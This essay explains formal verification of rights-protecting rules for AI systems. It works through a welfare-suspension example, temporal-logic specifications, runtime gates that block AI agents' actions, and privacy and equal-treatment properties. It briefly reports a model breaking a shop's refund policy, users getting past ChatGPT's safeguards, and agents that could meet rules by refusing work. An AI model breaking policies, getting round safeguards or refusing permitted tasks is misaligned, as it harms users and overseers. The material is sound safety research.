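# Formal verification of rights-protecting constraints on AI behavior

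## What it means to prove that an AI system respects a right

Formal verification means proving mathematically that every possible behaviour of a modelled system has a stated property. Engineers have long used it on microchips, robot controllers and medical devices. Some researchers now want to extend it to AI systems that act with little supervision. When such a system has power over people, one property worth proving is that it will respect their rights.

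Suppose an AI system at a welfare office may suspend a person's payments when the person seems no longer to qualify or fails to answer a request for information. A rule requires the office to send a notice and allow 14 days for a reply before suspending payments, to give reasons for any suspension, and to have a human official review the decision if the person asks. Could anyone prove, before the office switches the system on, that nobody will lose a payment in breach of this rule?

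No real agency runs this exact system, but New Zealand had a similar problem in 2026. A law in force from March required the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) to check the circumstances of about 330,000 people a year, and to suspend payments to anyone who did not return a form in time. Thousands of people lost money they should have received. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) attributes this to a gap in the legislation and a processing backlog. The gap was that nobody had thought to exempt a winter heating supplement for pensioners and veterans, and 16,270 people lost it, according to the review's figures in NEWS WIRE's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026). The backlog stopped main benefits for 2,460 people and supplementary payments for another 11,990. Some of them had returned their forms on time, but staff had not got to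 the forms before the deadline, as the ministry admitted in NEWS WIRE's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026).

### What testing leaves open

If testers run the welfare AI on 10,000 simulated cases and find no unlawful suspensions, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate, p, is below about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, the chance of a clean run, (1 − p)^10,000, would be less than 5%. At New Zealand's volume of 330,000 checks a year, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would still mean about 99 unlawful suspensions annually.

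More tests would shrink the number, but it would still depend on the assumption that the simulated cases resemble the real ones. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble, after which human drivers get used to it and start to drive more aggressively around it. The earlier miles are then weak evidence that the car is safe. They also point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. Welfare claimants can also be hard to predict. MSD expected about a third of the returned forms to need a staff member's attention, but around 80% did.

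A proof covers every possible history of a case, including the ones that nobody thought of. If one of five things can happen each day of the 14-day reply period (a letter, a reply, a phone call, a change of address, or nothing), a single claimant's file has 5^14, or about 6.1 billion, possible histories. Testers can run only a tiny fraction of them.

However, a proof covers only the histories of a mathematical model, judged against a property that somebody wrote down. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 AI scientists and officials, describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". It also separates verification (checking whether the builders built the system right) from validation (checking whether they built the right system). MSD's heating supplement failed on validation. Software that followed the statute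 perfectly would still have stopped the money, because the statute lacked the exemption its drafters intended. Proofs cannot close this specification gap, which is the difference between what a formal property states and what the right requires.

### The form of the claim

Every proof of this kind establishes a statement of the same shape:

C ∥ W ⊨ φ

In the formula C ∥ W ⊨ φ, C is the controller, the part of the system that chooses actions, and W is the world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. The sign ∥ means that the two run together, each reacting to the other, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The specification φ is the property to be proved, written in a formal language. The list of *funded projects* from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) describes this as a controller composed with a world model satisfying its specification. In the welfare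 case, C is the software that suspends payments, W contains the claimants, the post and the staff who open the forms, and φ is the rule about notice, reply, reasons and review.

"Satisfies" has an exact meaning, which rests on the idea of a trace: one possible sequence of events in the system's operation. For instance:

notice sent → 9 days pass → reply arrives → 5 days pass → payment suspended

C and W together generate a set of traces, one for each way that claimants, post and staff might behave. Treat φ as the set of all acceptable traces. The claim is then that the first set lies wholly inside the other, Traces(C ∥ W) ⊆ φ. One unacceptable trace refutes it. (Equal treatment needs a richer kind of property, since nobody can see discrimination in one person's trace alone.)

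### Always, eventually and once

To write φ, engineers mostly use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator □ means "always", at every point from now on, and ◇ means "eventually", at some point from now on. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), which applies such formulas to the conduct of AI agents, also uses ONCE for something that held at some point in the past. Two parts of the welfare rule then come out as follows:

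□(suspend → ONCE notice)

□(request → ◇ review)

The formulas require that whenever the system suspends a payment, it has sent a notice at some time, and that whenever a claimant requests a review, one eventually takes place. The notice formula has a specification gap, because a letter sent five years earlier about a different matter would satisfy it.

The notice formula is a safety property, a claim that something bad never happens. "Safety" here is much narrower than in "AI safety". Formally, every trace that breaks a safety property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Once the system has suspended somebody without notice, nothing that follows can make the trace acceptable. The review formula is a liveness property, a claim that something required eventually happens. Any finite beginning can still continue into a trace that satisfies it. A claimant who has waited three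 years for a review has therefore not yet suffered a violation under the formula, because the review might still come. Adding a deadline, such as "within 30 days of the request", turns the requirement into a safety property because any violation then happens at a definite moment.

Safety properties are also easier to check. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for AI agents, handles rules such as "this action only after that check". On a finite recorded trace, such a rule unfolds into a plain formula that an automatic solver can decide, whereas a solver cannot directly decide arbitrary temporal formulas over infinite traces. Many of the rules that people write for agents are safety properties, including all 15 practical policies in the *Agentproof* (2026) evaluation. However, those policies were aimed at preventing agent misbehavior, so the sample may well understate how often a right includes a duty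 to act.

A system can satisfy safety properties by doing nothing. For example, an AI that never pays anyone will never suspend a payment unlawfully. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) raises a related worry that, when agents make up their own plans, a guarantee over every plan they might generate may be intractable, or achievable only by doing nothing. The prohibitions therefore need to be combined with some liveness requirement, for instance that eligible people do get paid.

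Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can express duties directly, which none of these operators does. For example, one can use it to state that an office ought to send notice and, if it fails to, ought to repay the money.

### Model checking and theorem proving

Model checking is the more automatic of the two main methods of proof. A program checks every reachable state of a finite model. One claimant's file might record the days since the notice (none sent, or 0 to 14, so 16 values) and six yes-or-no facts: whether a reply has arrived, whether staff have read it, whether reasons are on file, whether the payment is suspended, whether the claimant has asked for a review and whether the review has taken place. The model then has at most 16 × 2^6 = 1,024 states, which a computer can check almost instantly. If the property can fail, the model checker returns a counterexample,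 a trace showing how the failure occurs.

Suppose that the software suspends a payment if staff have read no reply within 14 days of the notice, while φ forbids suspending anyone whose reply has arrived. The model checker would return a trace like one in which the notice goes out on day 0, the reply arrives on day 10, nobody opens it, and the software suspends the payment on day 14. This happened to claimants in New Zealand. The checker finds the trace only because the model treats "arrived" and "read" as separate events. If the modeller had assumed that staff read every form on the day it arrived, the checker would have reported that φ holds.

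Model checking gets harder as the system grows. If several claimants' files interact, say through a shared queue, the numbers of states multiply, and three claimants give more than a billion combinations. Theorem proving avoids enumerating them. A person or an AI constructs a deductive argument, as in mathematics, and a computer checks each step. The argument usually relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step of the system keeps true. For example, "The system sent every suspended claimant a notice at least 14 days before suspending" is true on the first day because the system has suspended nobody. If one can also show that sending a letter, filing a reply and suspending a payment each keep it true, it holds for any number of claimants, for as long as the system runs.

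Finding the right invariant and the argument for it used to take scarce experts a long time. Checking a finished proof is far easier, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it. Nobody therefore needs to trust a proof's author, which is important when the author is an AI. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of an ARIA programme on verified AI, Ammann wrote in May 2026 that AI had advanced faster than the programme expected when it began in 2024. ARIA therefore moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proof search scales up. In terms of the formula, ⊨ becomes easier to prove, but the people in charge still have to get φ and W right.

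They also need a C that they can reason about. The *Singapore Consensus* said in 2025 that existing methods could not give strong assurances about how frontier AI systems behave. A common way around this is a runtime gate, a small program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks those that break the rules. One can then verify the gate without needing to understand how the agent works.

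### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues developed the general claim into a research programme called guaranteed safe AI (GS AI). They define a GS AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a proof, a bound on a probability or something comparable. The world model must include every potential future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, should err on the side of caution. They use "safety" broadly, so a specification may also include liveness properties.

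Their formal version is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩:

- π, the policy, takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
- m, the world model, takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It is a set because for some matters, such as how many people will answer a new form, nobody has a single probability worth trusting.
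- ψ, the specification, gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1.
- V, the verifier, computes or estimates that value, and the guarantee holds if the result falls in a permissible range.

For the welfare AI, ψ(π, m) could be the highest probability, over all distributions m allows, that the system ever suspends somebody without notice. A classical proof would show that this probability is exactly 0. A ministry might make the political choice to accept one in a million instead.

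The definition allows stronger and weaker versions, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc testing is level 1. They count the guarantee as strong only from level 8 up, where the verifier can at least bound how much of the space of possibilities it has not covered.

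### Which rights, and whose duty

Some rights suit this treatment better than others. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, argue that AI systems should treat a core of human rights as constraints on whatever else they do. They limit the proposal to negative rights, which protect a person against interference, such as the rights to life and property. Positive rights entitle people to something, such as schooling or a pension. They argue that providing these is naturally the state's job, and that there is no reason every AI system should owe people health care.

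Negative rights correspond at best roughly to safety properties, and positive rights to liveness properties. The right to welfare money is positive, but it has a negative side, since nobody should interfere with a person's access to the money. Protection against unlawful suspension belongs to that negative side. Giving reasons is something the office must actively do, yet most of this duty can be captured by the safety property that the office never suspends payments before the reasons are on file.

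Qualified rights are harder to specify than absolute rights. An absolute right has no exceptions. Bajgar and Horenovsky give the right not to be tortured as a rare example, and its formula can be as simple as □¬torture, although "torture" would be hard to define. Most human rights are qualified, which means that the law may limit them when the limit is justified. A specification for a qualified right has to state when a limit is justified, and courts often decide this case by case. Bajgar and Horenovsky define behaviour as compliant with human rights if a particular adjudication system would judge it to be so. Under this definition, part of a right's content depends on judgments that nobody has made yet, which a formula written today can at best predict.

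Who bears the duty determines what a proof must include in C. Human rights law has mainly bound states, and Bajgar and Horenovsky would extend it to the organisations that develop AI and to mechanisms inside the systems. If the duty falls on the software alone, φ can cover only what the software does, such as sending notices and holding back suspensions. If it falls on the ministry, C must also include the officials, and one would have to prove that they open the post and carry out the reviews. A proof cannot make them do this, but a designer can reduce the harm from their failure by proving that no suspension takes effect while a reply is unread or a review is pending. With that property, MSD's backlog would have delayed decisions without stopping the income of people who had answered.

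### When the AI is the guardian

The AI systems discussed so far are ones people need protection from. A guardian AI is instead entrusted with protecting people's rights or checking institutions, such as one that polices the welfare office and can overrule it. A wrong specification is more serious for a guardian AI because the people it protects may be unable to correct the specification later.

In New Zealand, a staff member asked about the missing heating payments on 30 April, two days after the season's payments began. For three months staff and claimants kept raising the problem, some through their members of Parliament, and each time they were told that the system was working as the law required. The ministry's review later conceded that this answer was "technically correct", as NEWS WIRE reported. Senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August. A formal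 proof would have given the ministry stronger grounds for the same wrong answer. The error was corrected because people outside the system could keep complaining until somebody with the power to change it listened.

A guardian AI could weaken that route, particularly if officials come to treat its verdict as final. Ammann lists as an open problem for the programme whether institutions can adopt such technology without losing the channels through which people now keep those institutions roughly in line with their interests. Bajgar and Horenovsky want legislators and courts to keep the power to overrule what an AI system has learned about rights, because legal norms change and nobody today would want to live under those of the 19th century. They connect this with corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it.

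One could include in φ the power to amend the guardian's rules, and prove that the guardian never obstructs a lawful change to them. But a government that intends to violate rights may also use lawful changes to do so, and protection against such a government is one of the main reasons for wanting a guardian.

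## Notice, hearing, reasons and appeal as rules about the order of events

Procedural rights are the easiest rights to write as formulas. A right to notice, a hearing, reasons or an appeal mostly specifies the order in which events must happen, and an office's software already records the dates of many of those events. Checking that a letter went out 14 days before a suspension doesn't require judging whether the claimant was telling the truth or whether the suspension was fair.

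Developers already enforce rules of this kind on AI agents. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present Agent-C, a runtime gate whose rule language has the predicates Before and After. One of its rules requires an agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening an order. They tested it with simulated customers of two businesses that had written policies, an online shop and an airline. With the gate, conformance with the policies rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% follows from the design, because the gate discards every call that breaks an encoded rule, so it is not evidence that the encoded rules capture the policies' full meaning.

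### The welfare rule with days in it

To exclude the five-year-old letter that □(suspend → ONCE notice) accepts, one has to state which case a notice belongs to and how long ago it went out. Metric first-order temporal logic can express both, because its events carry arguments and its operators carry time intervals. *Maris* (2025), a system that enforces privacy policies on groups of cooperating AI agents, uses this logic to check actions against what has happened before. With c for the number of a case, and time counted in days, the welfare rule becomes:

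□(suspend(c) → ONCE[14,∞) notice(c))

□(suspend(c) → ¬(¬decision(c) SINCE request(c)))

□(request(c) → ◇[0,30] decision(c))

ONCE[14,∞) means "at some time at least 14 days ago". A SINCE B means that B happened and A has held ever since. The event decision(c) is a decision by a human official, so ¬decision(c) SINCE request(c) means that the claimant has requested a review and no official has decided it. The office may therefore suspend a payment only if notice went out at least 14 days earlier and no requested review is open, and an official must decide every request within 30 days.

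Suppose the office sends the notice on day 0, the claimant requests a review on day 10, and the software suspends the payment on day 14. The notice formula holds, since day 14 is the earliest day it allows a suspension. The deadline formula is still undecided, since the official has until day 40 to decide the review. The open-review formula fails because the software suspended the payment while the review was pending. No later event can change this, so these three events are enough to show that the system violates the rule.

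The same pattern covers unread replies like those in New Zealand's backlog:

□(suspend(c) → ¬(¬read(c) SINCE reply(c)))

However, the formulas also accept a history that no drafter would want. If the official decides on day 13 in the claimant's favour, the review is no longer open, and the software may suspend the payment the next day. One more formula excludes this:

□(suspend(c) → ¬ONCE decision_for_claimant(c))

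Even then, the office could open a new case on the same grounds the next morning. A model checker would report neither problem, because neither history violates a written formula, so the drafter has to think of both. A claimant who asks for a review on day 15 is also worse off than one who asks on day 10, because the software may already have lawfully stopped the money by then.

### What a deadline changes

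Because the deadline formula has a 30-day limit, a record that reaches day 41 without a decision violates it, whatever happens later. Without the limit, the formula would be a liveness property, which no finite record can falsify, as Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç note in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023).

Henzinger (1992) argues in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that bounded response, the claim that something good will happen within a certain time, has many characteristics of safety because time keeps moving. The argument depends on a clock that never stops. If an office may pause the 30 days while it waits for documents, or restart them with each new question to the claimant, then "within 30 days" can again mean only "eventually".

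An observer can detect a missed deadline, but software may not be able to prevent one. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which covers the European Union's data protection law, sorts events by what an enforcing program can do about them. The program can prevent suppressable events and bring about causable ones. It can at best observe other events. A policy is enforceable if some such program could keep the system compliant at all times. A runtime gate can suppress suspensions, so the notice and open-review formulas are enforceable. The deadline formula is not enforceable, because it depends on a human official's decision, which the gate can neither suppress nor cause.

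Officials do miss such deadlines. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned people whose welfare payments New York City had stopped or was about to stop. New York's regulations required a full hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within 12 more, but counsel conceded at oral argument that nobody observed these limits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case about disability benefits, the government admitted that claimants waited 10 to 11 months from requesting a hearing to getting a decision.

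A designer can replace the human event with one that software can cause. For example, if 30 days pass without a decision, the system cancels the proposed suspension. This formula is enforceable, and it gives the ministry a reason to hire reviewers. But a backlog would then keep some ineligible people on the rolls, which a legislature might not accept.

Agent-C has the same difficulty with its After rules, such as a rule that an agent must later close any file it opens. The gate lets the opening call through because the closing call may still come. When the agent tries to finish, the gate checks whether any required step is missing, and if so the run ends in an error state. Kamath and colleagues prove correctness for every run that ends normally, but a run that ends in error may leave the required step undone. In a claimant's case, that step could be sending the letter that explains how to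 appeal.

### A review that happens and a review the claimant can force

The deadline formula applies only to requests that enter the record. If the office's phone line is always busy and its web form never loads, nobody can make a request, and every trace satisfies the formula. The claimant needs the power to bring about a review even if the office would prefer not to hold one. No formula about single traces can fully express this power, because a trace doesn't show what people could have done, only what they did.

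Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), add an operator for such powers. They treat a system as a game in which each player, here the claimant, the officials and the software, chooses among the moves open to it. A strategy is a rule that picks a player's next move from the history so far. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ holds if the players in A have strategies that make ψ true whatever everybody else does. With ∀ for "in every history" and ∃ for "in some history", one can then write two different rights to a review:

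∀□(notice → ∃◇ review)

∀□(notice → ⟨⟨claimant⟩⟩◇ review)

The formula with ∃ holds if a review remains possible as long as everyone cooperates. The formula with ⟨⟨claimant⟩⟩ holds only if the claimant can make the review happen even if the office resists. Alur and colleagues call the first collaborative possibility and the second adversarial possibility.

One of their examples is a train that needs to enter a railway crossing. The train can request entry, and the controller can grant, deny or delay the request. Together they can get the train through, but the train alone has no strategy that guarantees entry. A claimant is in the same position when an office can grant, deny or delay a review. Whether it helps to assume the controller is fair depends on how strong the assumption is. Under weak fairness, the controller can't delay a pending request forever, but it can deny every request and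 make the train start again. Under strong fairness, the controller must eventually grant a request if requests keep coming, so the train can guarantee entry by repeating its request, but not by any particular time.

The open-review formula gives claimants a power that depends less on the office's good will. Suppose a gate enforces the formula and the office cannot refuse to register a request. A claimant who asks within the 14 days can then guarantee that no suspension takes effect before a decision:

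⟨⟨claimant⟩⟩□(suspended → decided)

The claimant still cannot force anyone to hold the review, but the office keeps paying while it delays, so the delay no longer hurts the claimant.

When every player sees the whole state of the game, the time needed to check such formulas grows in proportion to the size of the model. Checking gets much harder when players have only partial information, as claimants do. With one player acting alone, the time can grow exponentially. When several players with different partial views have to cooperate, Alur and colleagues show that no algorithm can solve the problem in general. Disability claimants in the 1970s were in roughly this situation. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Eldridge* that claimants could not personally examine the medical reports in their files, although their representatives could. It may still be practical to check a small model of one such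 case.

A strategy in the model is also no help to claimants who cannot carry it out. In *Goldberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted the observation that an appeal takes "security, awareness, tenacity, and ability which few dependent people have". If the model gives every claimant the move "submit a persuasive written statement", the proof may succeed but apply to few real claimants. The modeller should leave out moves that many real claimants cannot make.

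### Obeying the formulas without respecting the right

An office under pressure to save money could satisfy all the trace formulas above and still leave people without an income. The simplest way is to cut a payment to one cent. The software has executed no event called "suspend", so neither the notice formula nor the open-review formula applies. To repair this, one can write the property about the effect on the claimant, whatever label the software gives the action. For a person p:

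□(payday(p) → (paid(p) ≥ previous(p) ∨ lawful(p)))

On every payday, p must receive at least as much as last time unless lawful(p) holds, meaning that the office sent notice at least 14 days earlier and no requested review is open. This rule covers cuts to one cent, missed payments and software faults. It needs exceptions, for instance for people who have asked to leave the programme, and each exception adds a label that an office could misuse. The rule also misses payments that never start. If a pensioner's winter heating supplement fails to arrive at the beginning of the season, the rule isn't broken, because the pensioner still gets no less than the month before.

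Kamath and colleagues built a similar repair into Agent-C, which can check account data as well as the names of the agent's actions. Under the shop's policy, refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions and still tried to refund a credit card purchase to a customer's PayPal account. Agent-C blocks this by comparing the proposed payment method with the one on record for the order. However, the published condition also accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card", so by itself it does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Agent-C also depends on query functions that the tools' developers write, and on no other process changing the data between the check and the action.

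Rules requiring review are harder to repair. An official who approves every proposed suspension within three seconds still produces a decision(c) event each time and meets every deadline. The rule can add conditions that are checkable from the record: the reviewer took no part in the original proposal, opened the claimant's evidence before deciding, and kept the file open for some minimum time. Only the first condition seems hard to fake, since an official can open a file and leave it open without reading it.

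Another possible measure is how often reviewers side with claimants. In *Eldridge*, the parties offered the U.S. Supreme Court reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6% for the same system. The 58.6% rate counted only decisions that claimants had appealed after a first reconsideration. Among all denials of benefits, the rate was 12.2%, or 3.3% after subtracting the errors that reconsideration had corrected. The Court thought that bare statistics rarely measure fairness well. A reversal rate of zero over thousands of cases would be a good reason to investigate, but no rate proves that reviewers are actually considering the cases.

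Reasons raise a similar problem, because a sentence such as "You no longer meet the conditions" puts reasons on file but gives the claimant nothing to contest. A stricter format could require the office to name the rule it applied, the fact that triggered the rule and the source of that fact. A program can then check that the stated fact triggers the stated rule, and cryptographic methods can also prove that the office applied the announced rule to this person. Neither check shows that the claimant understands the letter. In *Goldberg*, the Court found no fault with New York's notices, but a caseworker also discussed doubts about eligibility with the recipient in person, and the Court thought the letter and the conversation together were probably the most effective way to communicate.

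Finally, a system can satisfy the formulas by never acting. Logicians call an implication vacuously true when its "if" part never happens. The standard remedy is to have the model checker search for a witness, a trace in which the "if" part happens and the rest of the formula still holds. If it finds no lawful suspension in the model, the model or the rule is wrong.

Kamath and colleagues measure an agent's utility by counting the tasks it completes while keeping to the policy. With Agent-C's gate, utility rose slightly, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, so the agents did not reach perfect conformance by refusing tasks. DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a second language model as the judge, did much worse on the shop tasks with a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B. Utility there was 9.6% with DynaGuard, 25.5% with no guardrail and 53.3% with Agent-C.

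### Who decides how much process is due

The formulas assume that the right requires 14 days' notice and a review on request. American courts decide what the right requires by weighing interests, and New York's experience shows how an orderly procedure can fall short.

After the plaintiffs in *Goldberg* sued, the city adopted a procedure close to the welfare rule above. A caseworker's superior had to send a letter with reasons, the recipient had seven days to ask a higher official for a review and could submit a written statement, and the city could not stop the money before that official had decided. With 7 in place of 14, the procedure satisfies the notice and open-review formulas. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless held it unconstitutional, because recipients could not appear before the deciding official, present evidence orally or question adverse witnesses. It considered written statements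 an unrealistic option for most recipients, who lacked the education to write effectively. The missing requirement is itself easy to formalize as one more event that must come before the cut-off:

□((stop(c) ∧ ONCE request(c)) → ONCE hearing(c))

In *Eldridge*, the Court listed six things that a *Goldberg* hearing must include. A trace can show part of each, but somebody has to judge the rest.

| Requirement | What a trace can show | What somebody has to judge |
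|---|---|---|
| Timely and adequate notice with reasons | The letter went out a set number of days before the cut-off | Whether the reasons are specific enough to answer |
| A chance to speak and to confront witnesses | A hearing took place before the cut-off | Whether the chance was effective |
| A lawyer, if the recipient retains one | The lawyer attended | Whether the recipient could realistically find one |
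| An impartial decision-maker | The decision-maker took no part in the original determination | Whether the decision-maker was biased |
| A decision based only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing | Everything the decision cites was in the record beforehand | Whether anything else influenced the decision |
| A statement of the reasons and evidence | The statement was on file before the cut-off | Whether it gives the real reasons |

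The Court required a prior hearing after weighing the recipient's interest in uninterrupted payments against the state's interest in saving money and staff time. It gave the recipient's interest more weight because stopping welfare during a dispute may take away "the very means by which to live". Justice Black objected in dissent that the state would have to keep paying people it owed nothing, and that nobody could tell from the decision "what tomorrow's balance will be".

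Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court reached a different result for disability benefits. A state agency had decided, from a questionnaire and medical reports, that Eldridge was no longer disabled. It sent him its reasons and invited a written response, but he could get a hearing only after the payments had stopped. The Court set out three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of error under the existing procedure and the likely value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including cost. It held that the existing procedure was enough because disability benefits do not depend on financial need, written medical reports settle most cases, and the cost of more hearings might fall on deserving claimants. The hearing formula above is therefore part of the right for welfare payments but not for disability benefits, and no verifier could have worked this out from the word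 "hearing" or from the system's code.

Putting numbers on the three factors wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose a prior hearing costs $200 and catches every mistake, and a wrongful cut-off does $2,000 worth of harm. The hearing is then worth its cost if more than 10% of cut-offs are wrong. If reversals count as mistakes, the 3.3% figure from *Eldridge* is below that threshold and the 58.6% figure is above it. The Court did not attempt this calculation, and added that financial cost alone is not decisive.

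This balancing does suit formal verification in one respect, because it produces a fixed rule for a whole programme. In *Eldridge* the Court weighed the risk of error across the generality of cases and set aside the rare exceptions, so engineers can encode the result until a court or legislature changes it. But a fixed rule can fail the unusual claimant. In *Goldberg* the Court accepted seven days' notice in general but allowed that fairness might sometimes require longer, and a formula with a fixed number can't express that exception. Software that followed the approved procedure perfectly would still have stopped Eldridge's benefits, and Justice Brennan's dissent described the reported consequences for his family: the lender foreclosed on their home, their furniture was repossessed, and parents and children slept in one bed.

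## Equal treatment and privacy as mathematical properties

The formulas for notice, hearings and review each apply to one case at a time. Suppose the welfare office suspends Maria's payments after giving notice, stating its reasons and offering a review. Her trace satisfies all the formulas. If the office would have phoned a man in the same position before suspending his payments, it has discriminated against her, but her file looks the same either way. Privacy leaks can be just as hard to see. If the office writes "case under review" to a claimant's landlord only when the claimant has a psychiatric diagnosis, the letter reveals the diagnosis without containing any medical information.

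Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a general theory of such requirements. An ordinary property P only has to contain all of the system's traces, T. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, and T as a whole must be one of those sets:

T ⊆ P (ordinary property)

T ∈ H (hyperproperty)

Under a hyperproperty, whether one trace is acceptable can depend on which other traces the system can produce. For example, a rule that reviews must average less than 30 days across all cases is a hyperproperty, since one slow review may be fine if the others are fast.

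Standard temporal logics can refer to only one trace at a time. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, add quantifiers over several traces. Let π and π′ be two traces, and let "file" stand for everything the office has on record about a claimant except sex. One can then write:

∀π ∀π′ □(file_π = file_π′ → decision_π = decision_π′)

Two claimants whose files differ at most in sex must get the same decision. An auditor could look for such pairs in the office's past records, but the records may contain no man whose file otherwise matches Maria's. The formula still covers this case because it quantifies over every trace the system could produce.

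Two finite traces are enough to show a violation of this formula, so it is a safety property of pairs of traces. A model checker can run two copies of the system side by side, one for a woman and one for a man, and search for a state in which the files match but the decisions differ. The model of a claimant's file described earlier had at most 1,024 states, so the pair has at most 1,024², or about a million, which is still easy to search.

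Some hyperproperties can hold for a design and fail for the program that implements it. This cannot happen with ordinary properties, because every trace of the program is one the design already allows. Clarkson and Schneider describe a design that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. It satisfies the policy that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret. A program that always outputs the secret implements this design but violates the policy. Clarkson and Schneider prove that safety hyperproperties do not have this problem, so a proof of the formula for Maria would carry over from design to program.

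### Non-interference and the secret ballot

Non-interference means that secret inputs have no effect on what the public can see. *Calculational Design of Hyperlogics by Abstract Interpretation* (2024) gives a compact definition, in which any two runs that start with the same public values must end with the same public values:

∀t₁, t₂: public_in(t₁) = public_in(t₂) → public_out(t₁) = public_out(t₂)

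No honest election satisfies this, because the published count depends on the secret votes. Ballot secrecy therefore needs a weaker version, which compares only runs with the same count:

∀t₁, t₂: (public_in(t₁) = public_in(t₂) ∧ count(t₁) = count(t₂)) → public_out(t₁) = public_out(t₂)

Suppose Ana and Carla vote yes and Ben votes no. If Ana and Ben swapped votes, the count would still be 2 to 1, so a private voting system must show an observer exactly the same thing in both runs. A system that publishes ballots in the order people cast them fails, since anyone who watched the queue could tell the two runs apart. Real systems often publish encrypted ballots, which look different every time. For these, cryptographers require only that no feasible computation can distinguish the runs.

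Ballot secrecy in this sense does not protect voters from the count itself. If all three voters vote yes, everyone knows how Ana voted. It also does not stop Ana from selling her vote if the system gives her a receipt. Preventing that requires a separate property. The proof covers only the observations included in the model. Clarkson and Schneider point out that one common definition of secure information flow allows a program to leak information through whether it finishes. Under that definition, a welfare website could freeze only for claimants with a certain diagnosis and still pass.

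### Differential privacy

Non-interference is too strict for published statistics, because any useful count depends on people's records. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, limits the effect of each record instead of forbidding it. Let M be a program that publishes a statistic with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

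Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

For example, to publish how many claimants have a psychiatric diagnosis, the office can add random noise x to the count, with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|x|). One person's record changes the true count by at most 1, and shifting the noise by 1 changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, so the inequality holds. The average size of the noise is 1/ε, which is one person for ε = 1 and ten people for ε = 0.1.

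The parameter ε limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the result. Suppose Maria's landlord knows everyone else's record and thinks there is a 10% chance that she has a diagnosis. After seeing the published count, the landlord can rationally raise this to at most 10.9% if ε = 0.1, 23% if ε = 1, and 94% if ε = 5. A proof of differential privacy with a large ε guarantees very little privacy. The values of ε also add up over repeated releases, so twelve monthly counts at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 1.2.

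The promise covers only what Maria's own record adds. If the statistics show that most people on her type of benefit have depression, the landlord could suspect that she does too, even if she had never been in the database.

Differential privacy also cannot govern the decision about Maria's own payments, because that decision ought to depend on her record. If the office wrongly refused 1% of eligible claimants, it could refuse at most 2.7% of ineligible ones under the inequality with ε = 1.

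### Contextual integrity

Privacy is often about who may tell what to whom. Maria wants her doctor to send a medical certificate to the welfare office, but not for the office to forward it to her landlord. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum, 2006) formalised the idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. In the paper's model, each message has a sender, a recipient, a person it concerns and a type of information. Positive norms permit a flow when some condition holds, and negative norms forbid it unless some condition holds. A flow is acceptable if it satisfies at least one positive norm and all the negative ones. The paper used this model to express parts of American laws on health, financial and children's data.

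For health information about a person p that the office sends to a recipient r, a norm might be:

□(send(office, r, p, health) → (assessor(r) ∨ ONCE consent(p, r)))

The office may send the information only to a medical assessor or to someone p has agreed to. This is a property of single traces, so a runtime gate can enforce it. However, the norm relies on the label "health". The letter that says "case under review" doesn't carry this label, so the norm allows it. Non-interference would rule it out, because the diagnosis determines whether the landlord gets a letter.

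Roughly, non-interference covers secrecy, differential privacy covers anonymity in statistics, and contextual integrity covers confidentiality between people who may lawfully hold the information. None of them can be used to decide whether the office should have collected the diagnosis. That depends on weighing the office's need for it against Maria's interests.

### Individual, counterfactual and group fairness

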